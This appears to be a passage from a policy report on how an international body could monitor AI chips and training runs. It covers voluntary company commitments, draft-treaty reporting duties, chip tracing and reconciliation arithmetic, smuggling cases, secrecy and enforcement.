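Before August 2026 the Commission relied largely on companies to offer access. OpenAI offered it access to its GPT-5.5 Cyber model, according to The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI but needs OpenAI and Anthropic*. According to IAPP's *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model*, Anthropic declined a meeting about its Mythos model with members of the European Parliament and the EU's cybersecurity agency, reportedly because the invitation came at short notice. Anthropic separately offered the agency access to Mythos, according to Pisonero Hernández. Voluntary access can be valuable, but each company chooses the model, the timing and the recipient.

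The United States still relies heavily on this approach for AI safety. On 29 September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed a White House accord on "Super Intelligence", the Trump administration's term for AI. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight. The original text gave no dates, but the companies agreed on some at a meeting with officials on 3 December.

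By 31 December 2026 each company is to form an internal safety team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. Minimum standards for those controls are due by 31 January 2027. By then the companies also "aim" to have an independent board committee meet to review compliance, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. Stan (2026) pointed out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

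An external auditor could see more than a government that only sends letters, especially if the company gives the auditor access to staff and systems. But the company hires the auditor, and the published commitments don't require the auditor to send its findings to the government or the public. A company could keep its promise by hiring an auditor on 31 December, then disclose nothing more for months.

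The accord also covers little of what a monitoring body would want from suppliers. Nvidia signed, but the audits cover model safety rather than chip sales. Amazon and Microsoft, the two largest cloud providers, did not sign. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reports that the White House was considering whether to give the accord legal force. A binding version could change who has to report and to whom.

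### Does any of this go to an international body?

None of the binding duties described here requires a company to report to an international monitoring body. The European Commission comes closest, since it can demand information on behalf of 27 countries from any company that sells AI models in the EU, wherever the company is based. But it enforces EU law, and neither the United States nor China has agreed to let it check their AI development.

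The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly wealthy countries, has run a voluntary reporting framework for AI developers since February 2025. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI were among the first to publish answers through it. Their answers describe how each company manages risk but do not list its chips or training runs. The UN's scientific panel on AI, created in 2025, assesses existing research and cannot demand company records.

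Governments may also be unable to pass on what they collect. US law keeps export licence information confidential unless the Commerce Secretary decides that releasing it is in the national interest. The EU's AI Act allows the Commission to share confidential information with foreign regulators under suitable agreements, but the provision doesn't mention international organisations. China's Data Security Law forbids companies from giving data stored in China to foreign judicial or law enforcement bodies without official approval. It is unclear whether an AI monitoring body would count as one of these.

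## What would an AI monitoring body gain from binding duties on these firms?

With binding information duties on chip vendors, data-centre operators and cloud providers, an AI monitoring body could notice missing chips without waiting for a tip-off. It would receive regular, comparable records from most large firms, and a firm that sent nothing would be breaking the law. The records would show much less about what people used the chips for, and they would be least reliable where a government was hiding its own AI project.

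No such body exists yet. At their May 2026 summit in Beijing, the United States and China agreed to hold talks on AI safety, but Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* warned that concerns about access, verification and security could complicate the talks. In November, *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), a paper by Chinese and Western researchers, concluded that workable arrangements still needed research, testing and discussion with governments and industry.

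### Who would report what?

One of the most detailed designs is a draft treaty by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research group that expects AI far beyond human ability to cause human extinction if anyone builds it with today's methods. Under their treaty, the United States and China would lead a coalition to prevent that.

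The draft treaty covers any cluster with more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025. Owners would declare these clusters to their national authorities. Each government would send the treaty's technical body a register of the chips' locations, types, quantities, serial numbers and connections. Governments would also have to report any training run above 10^22 operations before it started. The treaty would ban runs above 10^24 operations, a tenth of the EU's threshold for systemic risk.

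In Plan A, a scenario by the AI Futures Project, the United States and China reach an agreement in 2029 and pause development of the most advanced AI from 2035 to 2040. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) summarises the scenario's terms. Each side would declare its computing power, inspectors would count chips and audit data centres, and developers could train models only in audited clusters.

Other designs would track each chip from owner to owner. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) proposes a central database that would record every chip at manufacture and every transfer. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) would make the last recorded holder responsible for a chip that goes missing, so each seller would have a reason to check the buyer.

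Avellar and Grunewald (2026) wrote *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* mainly for US export control officials, but thought their methods could also help monitor an international agreement. They proposed that cloud providers report the computing power they supply to each customer. The United States already requires inventory logs and twice-yearly reports from data centres it has approved as "validated end users".

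| Who would report | What | To whom | How often | Proposal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Governments | Register of large chip clusters | The treaty's technical body | Within 120 days of the treaty taking effect, then at least every 90 days | Scher and colleagues |
| Governments | Planned transfers of AI chips | The treaty's technical body | At least 14 days before each transfer | Scher and colleagues |
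| Governments | Training runs above 10^22 operations | The treaty's technical body | Before each run | Scher and colleagues |
| Chip makers and later owners | Serial number, owner and declared use | A central database | At manufacture and at each transfer | *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* |
| Cloud providers | Computing power supplied to each customer | US export control officials or accredited auditors | Twice a year | Avellar and Grunewald |

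Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, compared eight proposals, including this draft treaty. Seven included a register of chip locations, six included production tracking, and five included reports on how much computing power people use. That order probably reflects how hard each measure is to carry out. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates a chip register as feasible in the near term, partly because fewer than two dozen factories could make advanced chips in 2023.

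### Tracing one chip through three firms

Suppose inspectors find an Nvidia chip with a legible serial number at a site that nobody declared. Nvidia's records show which server builder bought the chip, and the server builder's records show which reseller bought the finished server. Only the reseller knows who bought it next, so the body needs answers from all three companies.

If each of the three firms in the chain answered at the 56% rate of companies in the main Libya count, and their replies were independent, the monitoring body would get all three answers about 17% of the time. If a binding duty raised the rate to 95%, the body would get all three about 86% of the time.

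The 95% is an assumption and may be too high. In the round of chemical declarations for 2024, 87% of the governments that filed did so within a month of the deadline. At that rate, the chance of getting all three answers would be 66%. Companies facing fines might do better than those governments, or they might do worse if the questions were more awkward than those on a yearly form.

The replies may also not be independent. One government might discourage all three firms from answering, or all three might have the same lawyers. Suppose each firm answers 90% of the time in half of all cases, and 22% of the time in the other half, where the firms have something to hide. The average reply rate is still 56%, but the body would complete 37% of its traces rather than 17%. Almost all of the completed traces would be easy cases, and the body would complete only about 1% of the hard ones. It could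 therefore have a high average reply rate and still trace few smuggling cases.

The answers also have to be true. If firms answered 95% of the time and 10% of their answers were false, the chance of getting three true answers would fall to about 63%.

A register of transfers would help more than a higher reply rate, because the body wouldn't have to write the three letters, which would take fifteen weeks at five weeks a round. If every seller had reported each transfer, an official could look up the serial number in an afternoon, but would still need to check whether the last entry was true.

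### Counting chips sold against chips installed

Reconciling vendors' and operators' reports could reveal a problem even if nobody had found a stray chip. Suppose vendors report selling 1,000,000 AI chips in a year, while operators report installing 955,000. If each chip can do 10^15 operations a second, the missing 45,000, running at 40% of their top speed for 90 days, could perform about 1.4 × 10^26 operations. That is above the threshold in California's law and 140 times the limit in the draft treaty.

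A speed of 10^15 operations a second is about right for Nvidia's H100, which can do 989 trillion in the 16-bit number format often used for training. Nvidia's newer B200 can do about 2.25 × 10^15 in the same format, so if the missing chips were B200s, they could perform about 3.1 × 10^26 operations in the same 90 days.

A gap of this size may have an innocent explanation. It equals about 16 days of sales, so the chips could be on ships, in warehouses or waiting for a building to open. Some would also have failed. Avellar and Grunewald cite a study of 1,056 Nvidia chips at an American supercomputing centre, which replaced about 0.45% of them each year. At that rate, failures would explain 4,500 of the missing chips. To deal with this, the draft treaty counts a broken chip as a working one until officials have certified its destruction.

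Clerical mistakes are harder to allow for. A 1% error in the records would amount to 10,000 chips, which could perform about 3 × 10^25 operations in 90 days, or 7 × 10^25 if they were B200s. Whether that error matters depends on the limit the body has to enforce. The table shows how many missing chips could reach each of three limits in 90 days, again at 40% of top speed.

| Limit on a training run | H100s needed | Share of the million chips sold | B200s needed |
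|---|---|---|---|
| 10^26 operations (California's threshold) | 32,000 | 3.2% | 14,000 |
| 10^25 operations (the EU's threshold) | 3,200 | 0.3% | 1,400 |
| 10^24 operations (the draft treaty's ban) | 320 | 0.03% | 140 |

If records of a million chips had a 1% error, they would contain 10,000 mistakes. They would still be accurate enough to protect a limit of 10^26, though only narrowly if the chips were B200s. They would be far too inaccurate for the draft treaty's limit, because 320 chips would go unnoticed among that many mistakes. Epoch AI counted 20.2 million advanced AI chips worldwide, according to Koopmanschap and Barten, and a 1% error across all of them would be 202,000 chips.

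The body could track chips much better by matching serial numbers instead of totals. When it compares only totals, one operator's overcount of 5,000 chips hides 5,000 missing elsewhere. With serial numbers, each mistake leaves a particular chip unmatched, and the body can ask the buyer where it is. If follow-up questions resolved 95% of the 10,000 errors, the remaining 500 chips could still perform about 1.6 × 10^24 operations, which is above the draft treaty's limit. Inspectors would therefore have to look for some of them in person.

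### Coverage, early warning and silence

A sanctions panel writes only to firms it has heard of, but a reporting duty would require every firm above the threshold to file, including firms nobody suspects. The monitoring body would then know what normal trade looks like and could spot a reseller whose purchases had suddenly tripled. Vendors' reports would also name the buyers, so the body would know which operators should be filing.

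A standard form would make the reports comparable, unlike the mix of invoices and denials that panels receive. Without one, even careful firms may count different things. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) distinguishes an AI chip from the circuit board that carries it and the server that holds several boards. A vendor's report of 8,000 chips matches an operator's report of 1,000 servers only if each server holds eight chips. The draft treaty avoids some of this confusion by converting computing power into a common unit, the H100-equivalent.

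The more often firms report, the earlier a warning can come. The draft treaty's 90-day interval is as long as the training run in the illustration, so a developer that diverted chips right after one update could finish training by the next. With reports every six months, it could finish two such runs. The 14 days' notice of a transfer and the notice of a training run would come in time to stop the transfer or the run, but a developer planning to cheat wouldn't send either notice.

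Gan modelled why a delay of a few months could matter. In the model's main example, two countries have paused, and the one behind would at first need 12 months to catch up if it secretly restarted. Both keep adding chips during the pause, so after two years the country behind would need only 5.7 months. Once the catch-up time drops below about 6.9 months, in month 19, the burden of the monitoring needed to deter cheating outweighs the agreement's value to at least one side. Gan chose the inputs for illustration rather than estimating them from data. But if the real catch-up time were near seven months, a twice-yearly report could arrive after most of it had passed.

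A binding duty would also make silence a violation in itself. If 1,000 firms have to file and 950 do, the body can pursue the other 50 without proving that they did anything else wrong. Silence would also be a better sign of trouble than it is for a panel, because honest firms would rarely stay silent if it led to a fine. A smuggler would probably file a false report, which is harder to spot than a missing one but gives a prosecutor a signed document to use.

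### Should firms report to the body or to their governments?

Either way, national laws would have to back the duty, as they do for chemical and nuclear declarations. The choice mostly affects who sees the records first and who can change them.

In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025) distinguished between direct and indirect verification. In direct verification, a state or an international body checks another state's activities itself; in indirect verification, it relies on someone else, usually a national regulator. They expected countries to prefer direct verification when checking others, because the information is more reliable, and indirect verification when being checked, because they can protect their secrets. The United States and China would each be in both positions.

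Under the draft treaty, information would mostly reach the monitoring body through national authorities. They would collect declarations and sales records, and international inspectors could spot-check samples of the sales data. National officials already know many of the firms and can prosecute them. But Asia Society found that neither Washington nor Beijing has one clear authority for AI risk, so a report might have to pass through several offices before it reached the body.

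A government could also remove a secret project's chips from the list before passing it on. How easily the body could detect this depends on where the chips were made. When an American data centre installs Nvidia chips that TSMC made in Taiwan, the US government can't alter TSMC's production figures. If SMIC makes chips for Huawei and a Chinese company installs them, all three firms are under Beijing's authority, so all three could omit the same 50,000 chips and their records would still match.

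Direct reporting would not solve this, because a government can tell its companies what to write. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) acknowledges that governments may be able to make companies falsify records, and that it would be hard to prove conclusively that no secret government data centres exist. But direct reporting would mean that more people had to take part in the deception, and any of them might reveal it.

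Foreign suppliers could provide a further check. Koopmanschap and Barten note that only SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make the high-bandwidth memory that advanced AI chips need, and that ASML alone makes the machines that print the finest circuits. A monitoring body could use these firms' sales to a country to estimate roughly the most chips it could produce. This check would weaken as China built up its own suppliers.

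Taiwan probably couldn't sign the treaty, because most governments don't recognise it as a state. It accepts nuclear inspections under a three-way agreement with the United States and the International Atomic Energy Agency, and Scher and colleagues suggested a similar arrangement for AI chips. Without one, the body would lack the production records of the world's most important chip factory.

The best option is probably for firms to send the same report to their government and the body on the same day. The government could still correct a mistake, but it would have to explain the correction. Governments would resist this for military sites, and the draft treaty already allows more automated checks and less access for foreign inspectors at sensitive facilities. The body would depend most on a government's word at those sites.

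### False reports and hidden chips

Companies can file reports on time and still lie in them. In 2026 US prosecutors charged three men linked to the server maker Super Micro with conspiring to smuggle AI chips to China. As Avellar and Grunewald described the indictment, the scheme replaced servers that had already gone to China with non-working copies that had the right labels and serial-number stickers. An inspector who only counted boxes and read labels would have found nothing missing. One defendant also allegedly posed as an assistant from a local law firm during the inspection.

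Inspectors can detect this trick by switching the chips on, and they wouldn't have to test all of them. Suppose an operator has sold 500 of its 10,000 chips and replaced them with dummies. If inspectors test 60 at random, they have about a 95% chance of finding at least one dummy. Avellar and Grunewald also suggested ordering operators to send in randomly chosen chips within 24 to 48 hours, a deadline that would be hard to meet if the chips were in another country. Reports would still be useful, because inspectors need to know which chips to ask for. Similarly, the UN's *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) does not treat AI developers' own reports as a substitute for outside checks.

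Lies about how chips are used are harder to catch. An operator might truthfully report having 20,000 chips but falsely claim that it used them to answer customers' questions rather than to train a model. Under the draft treaty, inspectors could rerun some of the declared work to check the operator's claim. Harack and colleagues judged in 2025 that nobody could yet verify compliance with rules about what data centres compute, but that this might become possible after about five years of serious effort. Until then, chip counts can show only what an operator could have trained.

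New duties would also come too late for chips that smugglers have already moved. Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025 that smugglers had probably taken between 100,000 and 1 million H100s into China. Even 100,000 H100s could perform about 3 × 10^26 operations in 90 days. Epoch AI had traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million advanced chips to the companies that own them. Some of the other 4.5 million belong to known smaller firms, but Koopmanschap and Barten thought that hundreds of thousands to millions had no known owner.

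The body could begin with a census based on chip makers' past sales, as *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* proposes. The census would show who last had a smuggled chip, though not where it is now. Satellites can reliably find data centres only if they hold more than about 10,000 H100s, so an owner who split 45,000 chips among five sites might avoid notice. For this reason, *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) recommends tracking chips rather than searching for secret data centres. Older chips should become less of a problem over time, because most wear out or become obsolete within several years.

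Ordinary computers are a possible gap too. Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* argues that a secret project would need 5 to 10% of the world's computers, which no government could gather unnoticed, but accepts that this could change if production grew a lot. Plan A would limit sales of consumer chips, or redesign them so that they can't train AI, if production looks likely to reach about twice its current level.

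Countries outside the agreement would have no duty to report anything. The draft treaty would generally stop members from selling these countries AI chips or the equipment to make them, which would give them a reason to join. Vendors in member countries would report any sales the body did allow, so it would know roughly how many new chips an outsider had bought. This could work for a country that imports all its chips, but not if the United States or China stayed out.

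### Secrets, cost and enforcement

Companies have good reasons to keep their sales private. A list of Nvidia's customers would help its competitors, and a map of a country's largest data centres would help an enemy air force. Gan cites the political scientists Coe and Vaynman, who argue that arms control is rare because the openness needed to prove compliance can make a country less safe.

To reconcile sales with installations, the body needs serial numbers, dates and owners, but not more sensitive information such as prices, source code or the models themselves. Harack and colleagues proposed a data centre on neutral ground that both sides would inspect and that would run checks without revealing the data. Vendors and operators could load their lists of chips there, and officials would see only the serial numbers that didn't match. Nobody has yet built such a data centre, and the security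 problems are serious. Physical inspections would reveal locations anyway, so countries would have to accept some risk of spying in order to check on each other.

The paperwork should be cheap compared with the chips. At the 2025 price of about $31,000 for an H100, a million chips cost $31 billion, and monitoring them for $100 million a year would add about 0.3% to that each year. Avellar and Grunewald estimated that checking chips' locations by signal delay would cost under $1 million for the software and $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year for the servers. Inspections need far more staff. Avellar and Grunewald doubted that even the $450 million the Trump administration had requested for the US export control office in 2027 would fully meet its needs.

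Whether countries keep an agreement could still depend on the cost of monitoring. In Gan's example, both sides gain from cooperating for 19 months. Halving the cost of monitoring extends that period to 32 months, while doubling it means that they never both gain. A low reporting threshold would also burden universities and small companies. The draft treaty would deal with the largest clusters first and allow two years to find the smallest.

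NIPP (2026), an American security think tank, made the more basic criticism that Washington and Beijing were both wrong to treat AI as a weapon that inspectors can count and cap. It argued that AI is a general-purpose technology and that countries compete over chips, factories and skilled people. The criticism is partly right, because a chip count doesn't measure skill or new algorithms. But chips are on the think tank's own list, and inspectors can count them. Better algorithms are a harder problem, because they allow developers to build the same model with fewer chips. The limit on training would then have to come down over time, and as it did, smaller gaps in the records would start to matter.

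Reports also don't make anyone act on them. Under the draft treaty, the United States and China could each veto the technical body's decisions, much as a permanent member of the Security Council can end a panel. If the body found that 45,000 chips were missing in one of those countries, that country could veto the response. But a government that missed a treaty deadline would at least have broken a clear obligation, unlike one that ignores a panel's letter, and other members could see that the deadline had passed.

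Those members could then respond without a vote, for example by stopping chip exports or by restarting their own AI development. Gan's model relies on the threat of a restart to deter cheating, but a country that carried out the threat would end the pause that the reports were supposed to protect.
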